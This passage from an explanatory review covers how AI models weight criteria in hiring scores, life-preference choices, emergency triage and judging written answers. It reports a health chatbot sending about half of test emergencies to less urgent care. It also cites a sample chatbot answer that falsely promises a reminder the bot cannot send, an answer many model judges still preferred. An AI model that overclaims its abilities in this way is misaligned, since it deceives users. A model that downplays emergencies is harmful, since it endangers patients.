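An earlier experiment did have recruiters and models judge the same candidates, but it reveals little about weights. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) had 277 recruiters in Ecuador choose between two applicants for each of ten jobs, and gave the same task to agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The recruiters were much less systematic than the agents. A mixture of 89% random choosers and 11% standard AI agents came closest to matching the spread of the recruiters' behaviour. The researchers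 had matched each pair of applicants on education, experience and age, so there was often no strong reason to prefer either one, and even a recruiter with clear priorities might choose almost at random.

The form of the question also changes the weights. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three profiles instead of scoring them one by one, skills became the most important criterion by far, experience and reputation lost much of their weight, and education and the names gained some weight. If a platform measured the weights from scores and then used the model to rank candidates, its measurements would not accurately describe how the model ranked them.

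Asking for a yes-or-no decision can hide the weights altogether. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs and tested four models. For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version. Its yes-or-no decisions best matched a cutoff score of 53, so the weaker résumé still passed.

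When scoring candidates, the models gave required qualifications measurably different weights in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, so they were often doing more than counting how many a candidate had. In yes-or-no decisions, the differences were detectable in only 15 combinations. When comparing pairs of résumés, two of the models chose the stronger one less than half the time if it came first, so a researcher estimating weights from such choices would need to show each pair in both orders.

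### Small average effects of names

Gemini's average scores for women and for people with Arabic-sounding names were almost identical to those for European men, but some weights varied with the name. A candidate with an Arabic-sounding name lost 0.026 points when everything else matched the project, but lost 0.071 points less than a European man for having too little experience. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as applying fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong, because 0.071 is about 3% of the experience penalty. With 172,800 pairings, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

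The effects varied by job. When the researchers repeated the test with web content writers, female names lowered the average score. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models selected equally qualified candidates from different groups at different rates, and sometimes favoured historically marginalised groups. An average effect of zero for software developers therefore may not hold for another occupation or model.

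### Choosing between lives

An untrained model's weights came closer to people's in a study of personal preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed roughly 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Income, age at death, hardship at work and other details varied randomly. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either directly or after reasoning.

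They then divided each attribute's weight by the weight on income to get that attribute's value in money. The results had not appeared anywhere when the model made its choices, so it could not have memorised them.

| | Other people | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | – | 45% higher | 127% higher |
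| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 31% lower | 75% higher |

The model agreed with a randomly chosen person more often than two people agreed with each other. This is partly because people are inconsistent and chose the same story only 74% of the time when they saw a pair again. It is also partly because the model tended to follow the majority. The values implied by its direct answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences.

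Reasoning made the model agree with people's choices more often but moved its weights further from theirs. Someone who tested only agreement would choose the reasoning version, although it valued a longer life at more than twice what people did. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, which often decide the choice, while a trade-off between income and years of life may depend more on intuition.

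General writing contains a lot about what people want from their lives, which may be why the model got fairly close to the average. It did less well with individuals. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, sex and family situation, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. Neither addition noticeably improved its estimates.

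## Emergency triage: missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals

A model that tells a seriously ill patient to stay at home may have failed to recognize the danger, or it may have recognized the danger but treated the risk as too low to justify a trip to hospital. Emergency triage is a good place to separate these failures, because the decision depends on one uncertain fact, whether the patient has an emergency, and the only errors are missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. In 2026 researchers reported that a consumer health chatbot had missed about half the emergencies in a test. A second team found that similar models ranked the same patients by risk very well, and attributed much of the problem to how the chatbot weighed the two errors against each other. That explanation fits part of the evidence, but all the emergencies used to calculate the miss rate came from two medical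 scenarios.

### The referral threshold

Suppose a patient has probability p of needing emergency care, and a missed emergency is R times as costly as an unnecessary referral. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Not referring is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × R. Referral is the cheaper choice when pR is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above

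p* = 1/(1 + R)

| Cost of a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral (R) | Refer when the risk is above | Patient with a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Do not refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | Do not refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | Refer |

Two nurses who agree that a patient's risk is 12% will therefore disagree about referral if one has an R of 5 and the other an R of 10. A nurse with an R of 10 who wrongly estimates the risk at 5% will make the same decision as the nurse with an R of 5. An observer can't tell from the decision alone whether a nurse misjudged the risk or cares less about missing an emergency.

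### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 medical scenarios. They wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with findings such as blood test results added. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 cases. For each case, the tool had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers, accepting two adjacent options where both were reasonable.

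The emergency department was the only correct answer in 64 cases, and the tool recommended a less urgent option in 33 of them (52%). All 64 were versions of two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed none of the 128 cases in a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

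The tool's explanations suggest that it had often detected the danger. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". When the physicians considered either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours acceptable, the tool chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Both observations are consistent with a high threshold for emergency referral, though a model's written reasons are weak evidence of what determined its answer.

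### Asking for the risk and the decision separately

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reused these cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) to find out whether poor judgment of risk or a high threshold caused the errors. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health.

One case is a 58-year-old former smoker who has passed red urine once and now feels fine. In one conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability that he needed emergency care now, without mentioning a decision or the consequences of a mistake. In another, they asked whether he should go to the emergency room, yes or no. They repeated the second question while stating how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

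To recover the ratio behind a model's decisions, they fitted a logistic regression of those decisions on its own probabilities. The method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers and assumes that the odds of referral depend on the difference between the two expected costs:

log-odds of referral = p × (cost of a missed emergency) − (1 − p) × (cost of an unnecessary referral)

When this is written as a regression on p, the intercept is minus the weight of an unnecessary referral, and the slope is the sum of the two weights. With an intercept of −2 and a slope of 12, an unnecessary referral has a weight of 2 and a missed emergency a weight of 10, so R is 5. Referral becomes more likely than not at a risk of 2/12, or 16.7%, as the formula for p* predicts. An intercept of −4 and a slope of 24 would give the same R but describe a model whose decisions follow the threshold more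 strictly, so only the ratio of the weights is meaningful.

For their main comparison, the researchers excluded cases in which physicians considered either the emergency department or a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours acceptable, which left 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. About 85% of its referral decisions were therefore correct, compared with 89% for a tool that never referred anyone.

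The four models in this comparison ranked the cases well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is another name for the AUC that measured ranking in the human rights cases. By default, the models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a hidden preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of the tool's poor result.

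A model could get a high AUROC here just by recognising asthma attacks and ketoacidosis, so a wider analysis of 1,248 cases is more informative. With the borderline patients counted as emergencies and more scenarios added, there were 640 emergencies from 20 scenarios, and the AUROC was still 0.88 to 0.94.

### What one cost ratio leaves unexplained

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, without more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms, so this result suggests that the original decisions had made poor use of the model's own risk estimates.

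Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the deployed tool. With GPT-5-mini's probabilities, it could have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate, so no single cost ratio fully explains its behaviour. They suggest that it may not have followed one consistent set of priorities. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it also sent 65% to a doctor, which a simple reluctance to use medical resources would not explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it favoured the middle of the scale.

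The researchers also could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. The answer options differed too. ChatGPT Health could recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the models in the reanalysis had to answer yes or no about the emergency room. A model may therefore answer yes for a patient it would have sent to a doctor the next day if that had been an option.

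The answer format can change the results considerably. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the basic versions of the four emergency descriptions. With the original prompt, the models chose too low an urgency level 17% of the time. When the patient wrote in everyday language and the model could answer freely, the rate was 50%, but it fell to 21% when the model had to answer the same messages with one letter. Every miss in the free answers was advice to be seen the same day, which the language models scoring the answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers also included advice to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high.

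A physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma case needed the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the tool's 33 misses were not failures to recognise an emergency or signs of a poor trade-off. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the original test did not reflect how people typically use the product.

Some separate evidence suggests that models can detect an emergency and still not act on it. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they read 60 cases. A simple classifier could identify the emergencies from this activity with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model had to answer with a letter or in prose. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. But a classifier can find information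 that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the model had detected the emergencies.

### Default ratios and stated ratios

When the prompt gave no priorities, every model in the reanalysis put more weight on avoiding missed emergencies than on avoiding unnecessary referrals. This preference ranged from moderate to strong, depending on the model and the level of reasoning. A hospital that upgraded its model or raised the reasoning level could change its referral policy without knowing it.

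These ratios depend on the models' own probabilities, most of which were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers patients whose risk it estimates at above 20%, which implies an R of 4. If half the patients it rates at 20% turn out to be emergencies, its real threshold is 50%, and in effect it weights missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals equally. The ratio describes how the model acts on its own estimates, and it can differ a lot from the trade-off that patients experience.

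Most models changed their decisions in the right direction when the prompt stated how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral. With reasoning, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt made a missed emergency 100 times as bad or only a tenth as bad. As with the human rights court's weights, stating a trade-off in the prompt often works, but an organisation would have to check each model.

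The earlier paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reported less consistent results across four diagnosis tasks, in which the models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Stating a ratio moved GPT-5's decisions in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Asking a model for its ratio was also less reliable than measuring it. With minimal reasoning, the penalties GPT-5 reported predicted 24% of its decisions, worse than guessing among the three options. Penalties inferred from its behaviour matched 82%, although the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions.

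The same paper raises a more basic doubt about the method. A model's estimate of risk and its priorities may not be as separate as the threshold formula assumes. Telling the models the correct probability should have changed only their estimates of risk, but they also deferred less readily, so the trade-off implied by their decisions changed too.

### Nurses judging who is at risk

Research on nurses has mostly measured how they judge risk, and much less often the threshold at which they act. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students which patients were at risk of sudden deterioration. The 25 cases, including five repeats, came from real emergency admissions. Patients counted as at risk if they had later died, been resuscitated or gone to intensive or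 high-dependency care. The nurses judged every case on paper, then again about a week later using a monitor and a computerised mannequin that breathed and moaned.

The correlation between their judgments and the patients' outcomes (achievement) fell from 0.55 on paper to 0.50 with the mannequin, and the decline was equal for experienced nurses and students. The nurses were about as consistent as before, but the match between their weights and the best weights (G) fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a change of borderline statistical significance. This shift is much smaller than the one between the San Diego judges' paper cases and their courtrooms. However, the mannequin was still a simulation, and everyone did the paper cases first.

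Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, compared how strongly each cue was related to the outcomes with how strongly it was related to the nurses' judgments. The figures are median shares of the total weight for nurses and students combined.

| Cue | Share in predicting outcomes | Share in judgments on paper | Share in judgments with the mannequin |
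|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| Consciousness | 0.301 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Heart rate | 0.248 | 0.265 | close to the outcome share |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

By this measure, nurses underused breathing rate, consciousness and blood pressure, and relied on temperature about three times as much as they should have. They slightly overused heart rate in the paper cases but used it appropriately with the mannequin. Experienced nurses gave consciousness and blood pressure a little more weight than students did.

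The result for temperature is doubtful because the shares come from simple correlations, which attribute to a cue some of the influence of other cues that vary with it. In a regression on the paper judgments, temperature added nothing once heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness were included. The nurses may have paid little attention to temperature and reacted to other signs that tended to accompany a fever.

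Working conditions may also change the weights. In *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2014), 34 experienced nurses and 63 students assessed 12 simulated patients with 20 seconds for each, and another 13 with no time limit. The weight on heart rate was 0.298 without the limit and 0.098 with it. Breathing rate had the largest weight in both conditions, and accuracy was about the same. The two conditions used different patients, which could explain some of the change.

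None of these weights gives the nurses' R. A nurse who calls few patients "at risk" may think deterioration is unlikely or may want to avoid false alarms, and a regression on the cues alone can't distinguish the two. In *The effects of time pressure and experience on nurses' risk assessment decisions*, Thompson, Dalgleish and colleagues came closer to measuring R by applying signal detection analysis to the decisions of 241 experienced nurses. This method separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they say yes. But readiness to say yes depends both on how common the nurse expects emergencies to be and on how serious the two errors are.

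### Learning a hospital's own ratio

Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital choose a target ratio and supply a modest number of locally reviewed cases. Software can then find the threshold on the model's probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. Suppose a hospital reviews 200 patients, 20 of whom needed emergency care, and compares three thresholds:

| Refer when the model's probability is above | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 5 | Cost if R = 10 |
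|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 40 | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| 20% | 3 | 22 | 25 | 37 | 52 |
| 40% | 8 | 8 | 16 | 48 | 88 |

The best threshold is 40% if R is 1, 20% if R is 5 and 10% if R is 10. Choosing the threshold this way works even if the model's probabilities are too high or too low, as long as it ranks patients correctly and the relationship between its estimates and real risk stays stable. With only 20 emergencies, the best threshold could easily change. One more missed emergency at the 10% threshold would make 20% the better choice when R is 10.

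The proposal needs a target ratio, but the rheumatologists described their own weights poorly, which suggests that asking staff for one is risky. The hospital could instead infer the ratio from staff decisions, as researchers did with radiotherapy plans. If staff missed three emergencies among these patients and made 22 unnecessary referrals, they acted as though R was between 2.8 and 9. If R were below 2.8, the errors in the bottom row would have a lower weighted total, and if it were above 9, those in the top row would.

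This calculation assumes that staff could have achieved the results in the other two rows. If they rank patients less accurately than the model, their errors reflect poor ranking as well as priorities. To separate the two, the hospital would need each nurse's risk estimates for the same patients, recorded separately from the decisions. The regression that recovered the models' ratios would then work for nurses too. The hospital would also have to compare the estimates with the patients' outcomes, since nurses' probabilities may be no better calibrated than the models'.

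Most ordinary cases would be of little use for estimating R. An R of 5 and an R of 10 lead to different decisions only for patients whose risk is between 9.1% and 16.7%, so a data set of obvious emergencies and minor complaints would fit either value. The hospital would have to find or write borderline cases. It would also have to follow up the patients it did not refer, because some may have gone to another hospital or died at home, and any missed emergencies would otherwise be counted as correct decisions.

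A single ratio for the whole hospital could also be misleading. When the emergency department is full, an unnecessary referral does more harm because it delays other patients, so a good nurse may raise the threshold for referral. A nurse may also raise it at the end of a long shift because they are tired. The hospital would want a model to learn the first habit but not the second, and the hospital could tell them apart only if its records included how full the department was and how long the nurse had been working.

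## Language models as judges of written answers: noticing a criterion and weighting it

Many developers now use language models to pick the better of two answers, because expert reading is slow and expensive. A judge of written answers may fail to notice that an answer is inaccurate, or may notice but give more weight to something else, such as tone. Three studies from 2026 measured noticing and weighting separately. They found that a model can recognise a criterion that barely affects its verdict, and that changing only how much each criterion counts can bring its verdicts closer to a chosen standard.

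### Same observations, different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 language models which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs drawn from 17 public collections. In separate requests, each model compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, empathy and length. The researchers call these comparisons *perception*, and the importance a model gives each attribute *prioritisation*.

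In one pair, a user had asked a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. In answer A, the chatbot said it had no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm. In answer B, it promised to send the reminder. All 21 judges found B more direct. Seventeen found A more open about its limitations, and the other four gave no consistent answer. Yet 10 judges preferred A overall and 11 preferred B. Seven people who compared the same answers all agreed on both attributes but split 3 to 4 on which answer was better overall.

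When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures cover 19 judges because Cao and colleagues excluded two small models that mostly picked whichever answer appeared second.

The 85.9% agreement rate overstates how often the judges agree. It counts only the comparisons, about 22% of the total, in which both judges kept their answers when the order of the two responses was swapped. With a single reading and no filter, agreement falls to 69.5%. The judges gave their overall verdicts only once, so the filter made them seem to agree more on attributes than on verdicts. On a matched set of pairs without the filter, they agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of winners.

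Agreement was also low on some of the attributes that mattered most. Across all 21 judges, those who chose different winners agreed 92.5% of the time on which answer was wordier, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Chance agreement would be 50%. Correctness had one of the largest weights, so many disagreements about the winner were probably disagreements about the facts. In the milk example, 20 judges rated B as better grounded, although a chatbot without a timer can't do what B promises. Some of them may have missed the problem rather than noticed it and given it little weight.

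Two judges sometimes chose different winners even when they agreed on every attribute both had settled. This happened 14.5% of the time when they had both settled at least 20 attributes, and 7.5% of the time when they had both settled at least 40. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from attributes that one judge had not settled, though the stricter threshold also selects pairs of answers that are easier to tell apart.

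### How far the judges' weights differ

Cao and colleagues used policy capturing to estimate each judge's weights, fitting a logistic regression of its verdicts on its own attribute comparisons. Weights fitted to different halves of the data were very similar for the same judge (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between judges was 0.61. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94, so the judges did weight the attributes differently. The differences persisted when the researchers fitted every judge's verdicts to the same majority reading of the attributes. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

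Judges can weight criteria differently and still reach mostly the same verdicts. The fitted equations predicted 82.2% of the judges' own choices. Replacing a judge's weights with those of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, lowered this only to 79.9%, while replacing the attribute readings lowered it to 73.9%. The researchers point out that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so the figures do not show that reading the attributes matters more than weighting them. The small loss from replacing the weights does fit Dawes's flat maximum, which predicts such a result when many attributes favour the same answer.

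### Three ways to move a judge

The researchers then tried to make the judges agree with outside labels. People labeled nine of the 17 collections, AI labeled two, and the other six have labels from benchmarks, which may define the better answer as the correct one or the one that follows instructions. Judges that match the labels more closely therefore do not always agree more closely with people.

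*Reweighting* leaves the judge and its attribute comparisons unchanged and fits new weights to the labels. It works like bootstrapping, except that the equation is fitted to someone else's choices. Suppose a judge's weights are 1.0 for openness about limitations and 1.2 for directness. In the milk example, A scores 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so B wins. If an organisation's labels imply weights of 1.5 and 0.8, A scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and wins, without the judge rereading the answers.

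Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. A good part of the gain came from one collection, RM-Bench, where agreement rose by 29 percentage points. In the RM-Bench pairs used, the label always favours a plain answer over an elaborate, formatted one, so the new weights could raise agreement simply by favouring plain style. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. In the nine collections with human labels, agreement rose from 62.3% to 67.0%.

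The method can also make a good judge worse. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, the model Kimi-K3's agreement with the labels fell from 93.5% to 80.5% after reweighting. Its own verdicts probably drew on knowledge that was lost in reweighting because a weighted sum of attributes could not express it. The C term in the lens equation measures the same kind of loss for human experts.

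The researchers compared reweighting with two alternatives on four judges. One was fine-tuning the judge itself on the labels, and the other was a rubric that named the six attributes with the largest weights in the labels. The table gives the percentage of labels each version matched.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
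| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per collection | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per collection | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric naming six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting the same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

With 256 labels per collection, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges. Each label records which answer won, but not whether the judge misread an attribute or gave it the wrong weight. Fine-tuning has to fit both the readings and the weights to the same few labels, while reweighting fits only the weights. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue would require at least 1,305 labels for 87 weights, so 256 can improve the predictions but are too few to determine the weights precisely.

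Fine-tuning on all the labels gave the best results for three of the four judges. With enough examples, it can correct how a judge reads an answer, or teach the judge that detail matters for one question and brevity for another. Reweighting applies one set of weights to every question in a collection, and it uses only the direction of each difference, so a trivial error counts as much as a disastrous one. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

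Reweighting needs few labels but a lot of computation. Comparing two answers on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests, while a fine-tuned judge needs one. Using only six attributes cuts this to 12 requests and loses about one percentage point.

The rubric improved all four judges but brought the weights of only three closer to the target. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose from 63.8% to 66.8% while the cosine similarity between its weights and the target weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54. A rubric that names correctness and brevity does not specify how much brevity makes up for an error, and it can include only criteria that someone has put into words. The prompts based on the human rights court's weights did describe how strongly each fact counted.

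The rubric may also have changed how the judges compared the answers on individual attributes. With the rubric in the prompt, the original attribute comparisons predicted the judges' verdicts less well, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Asking the attribute questions again with the rubric included would test this, but the study did not include that test.

A judge adapted to one set of labels by any method may be wrong for another. Choosing the wordier answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, one of the two AI-labelled collections, but only 27% in a benchmark called PPE Best-of-K. Similar labels are also used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, so the choice of labels matters for that model too.

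### Recognising the better source

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested more directly whether a recognised cue affects a verdict. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. In the central test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked a model, in separate requests, to name the source with the better record and to choose which report to support. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's choices shifted.

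A source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers provides no information, so a judge should follow the better source and switch after the swap. The table gives results for five of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the models gave more weight to reports based on independent observations than to reports repeating a single observation.

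| Model | Named the better source | Shift when the records swapped (points) | Effect of independent reports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always named the better source, but its choices did not change at all. GPT-6 Sol switched every time. Nothing else distinguished the two reports, so even a small weight on a source's record, applied consistently, would settle the choice, and the switching does not show that GPT-6 Sol gives the record a large weight. The 0.7 figure also does not show that GPT-6 Sol always ignores independence. Another test compared two speakers repeating one observation with two reporting separate ones, and there independence shifted its choices by 42.3 points, so a weight measured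 in one arrangement of the evidence may not hold in another.

Naming the better source is also an easy test of recognition. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly more than 99% of the time, but it recalled both sources' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. It never recognised when the two records were equal. Its choices also shifted by 43.7 points depending on the order of the reports in the prompt, which should not matter. Most of the models were right at least 96% of the time when a trusted record settled the disputed fact, so a test of only clear cases would have hidden these differences.

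Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the cue. Restating the relevant facts next to the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, which did not reveal the answer, raised the effect by a further 39.2 and 47.2 points respectively, to about 65 in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point, although the rule made the model respond more to whether reports were independent. A weighting rule can therefore increase the use of a cue much more than a list of facts does, at least in the larger models.

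### Information that does not reach the answer

A model's reply about what it recognises may not reflect all the information it has processed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside the models with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The study treats a model as two lenses in series. The first turns the cues in a text into internal activity, and the second turns that activity into an answer. Probes test the first lens, while the lens equation describes how the answers relate to measurable features of the text.

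Laubrock asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Given one human and one AI text, the typical probe ranked them correctly about 83% of the time for short chat messages, 97% for newspaper passages and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often correct only about 50% of the time, and sometimes much less. After post-training, Qwen3-8B rated the AI text as more AI-like in only about 24% of newspaper pairs.

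A general bias towards answering "human" could not produce a figure that low, because it would affect both texts equally. The model must have treated some signs of human writing as signs of AI. Laubrock's lens analysis of the chat messages supports this. For most post-trained models, the matching index G was between −0.49 and −0.61, so their weights were largely the opposite of the valid ones. They treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs.

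Post-training made these judgments worse on average, lowering d′, a measure of how well the answers separate the two classes, by 0.34. For a model at chance, that would reduce correct rankings from 50% to about 41%. As with the triage models, the probes' success does not prove that the models had recognised the author, because classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes.

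Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before post-training, probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six models, but the answers of one model, Apertus, ranked a true statement above a false one in only about 27% of pairs. After post-training, its answers ranked every pair correctly. The training data may explain the difference between the tasks. In the data for Apertus and another model, OLMo 2, Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge who had written a text.

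To test that explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of who had written a news text. Some copies of the model got correct labels and others got random ones. The table shows roughly how often their answers then ranked a human-written and an AI-written text correctly.

| Texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts of the kind used in training | 54% | over 99% |
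| Newspaper passages by other writers | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Short chat messages | 44% | 34% |

The model learned from fewer than 2,000 examples to use information it had barely used before. Training on the same examples made it worse on the chat messages, because the features that distinguish AI text in news do not distinguish it in the same way in chats. A hospital or bank that trained a judge on one kind of case could have the same problem with another.

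Post-training also changed how much weight the models gave to a fact stated in the prompt. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. A judge who took this at face value would raise the log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, when the stated figure rose from 20% to 80%. Before post-training, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the increase came from the models giving more extreme answers in general, and rewording the sentence that stated the percentage changed the size of the increase.

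### Judging executive decisions

Most of the human labels in these studies come from people comparing chatbot answers, not from experienced staff. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts judge the answers. Forty-seven people with business experience in Europe wrote 413 tasks based on real cases, and two experts graded each answer from six leading models. They scored five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, checked the answer against a list of requirements written for that task, and ranked the six answers. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then did the same grading.

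The study measures agreement between two judges using Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Basis for the order | Two experts | Model judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Scores for the five qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

In the direct rankings, two experts put about 67% of pairs in the same order, while the model judge and an expert agreed on about 74%. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the model's more widely spread scores. Across the five qualities, it gave the best model an average of 4.54 out of 5 and the weakest 2.72, while the experts gave 4.14 and 3.04. But stretching the scores does not change the order of the answers, so it can't by itself raise agreement on that order. A likelier explanation is that the model judge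 was less erratic than individual experts, much as equations fitted to clinicians' judgments were more consistent than the clinicians.

The spread matters when a decision depends on a cutoff. To pass, an answer in the study needed an average of at least 3 across the five qualities. The weakest model's average was just above 3 by the experts' scores but clearly below it by the model judge's. The model judge was also stricter on the checklist, crediting the weakest model with 27.2% of the requirements, compared with 37.8% from the experts.

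These figures don't show whether the model judge weighed the five qualities as the experts did. An expert who scored an answer highly on one quality usually scored it highly on the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82, so a judge that considered mainly one quality could still rank the answers similarly to the experts. Testing this would require answers in which the qualities conflict, such as a well-reasoned plan that overlooks a required consultation with a German works council and a weaker plan that includes it. The study also tested only one model judge, and another might weigh the same qualities differently.

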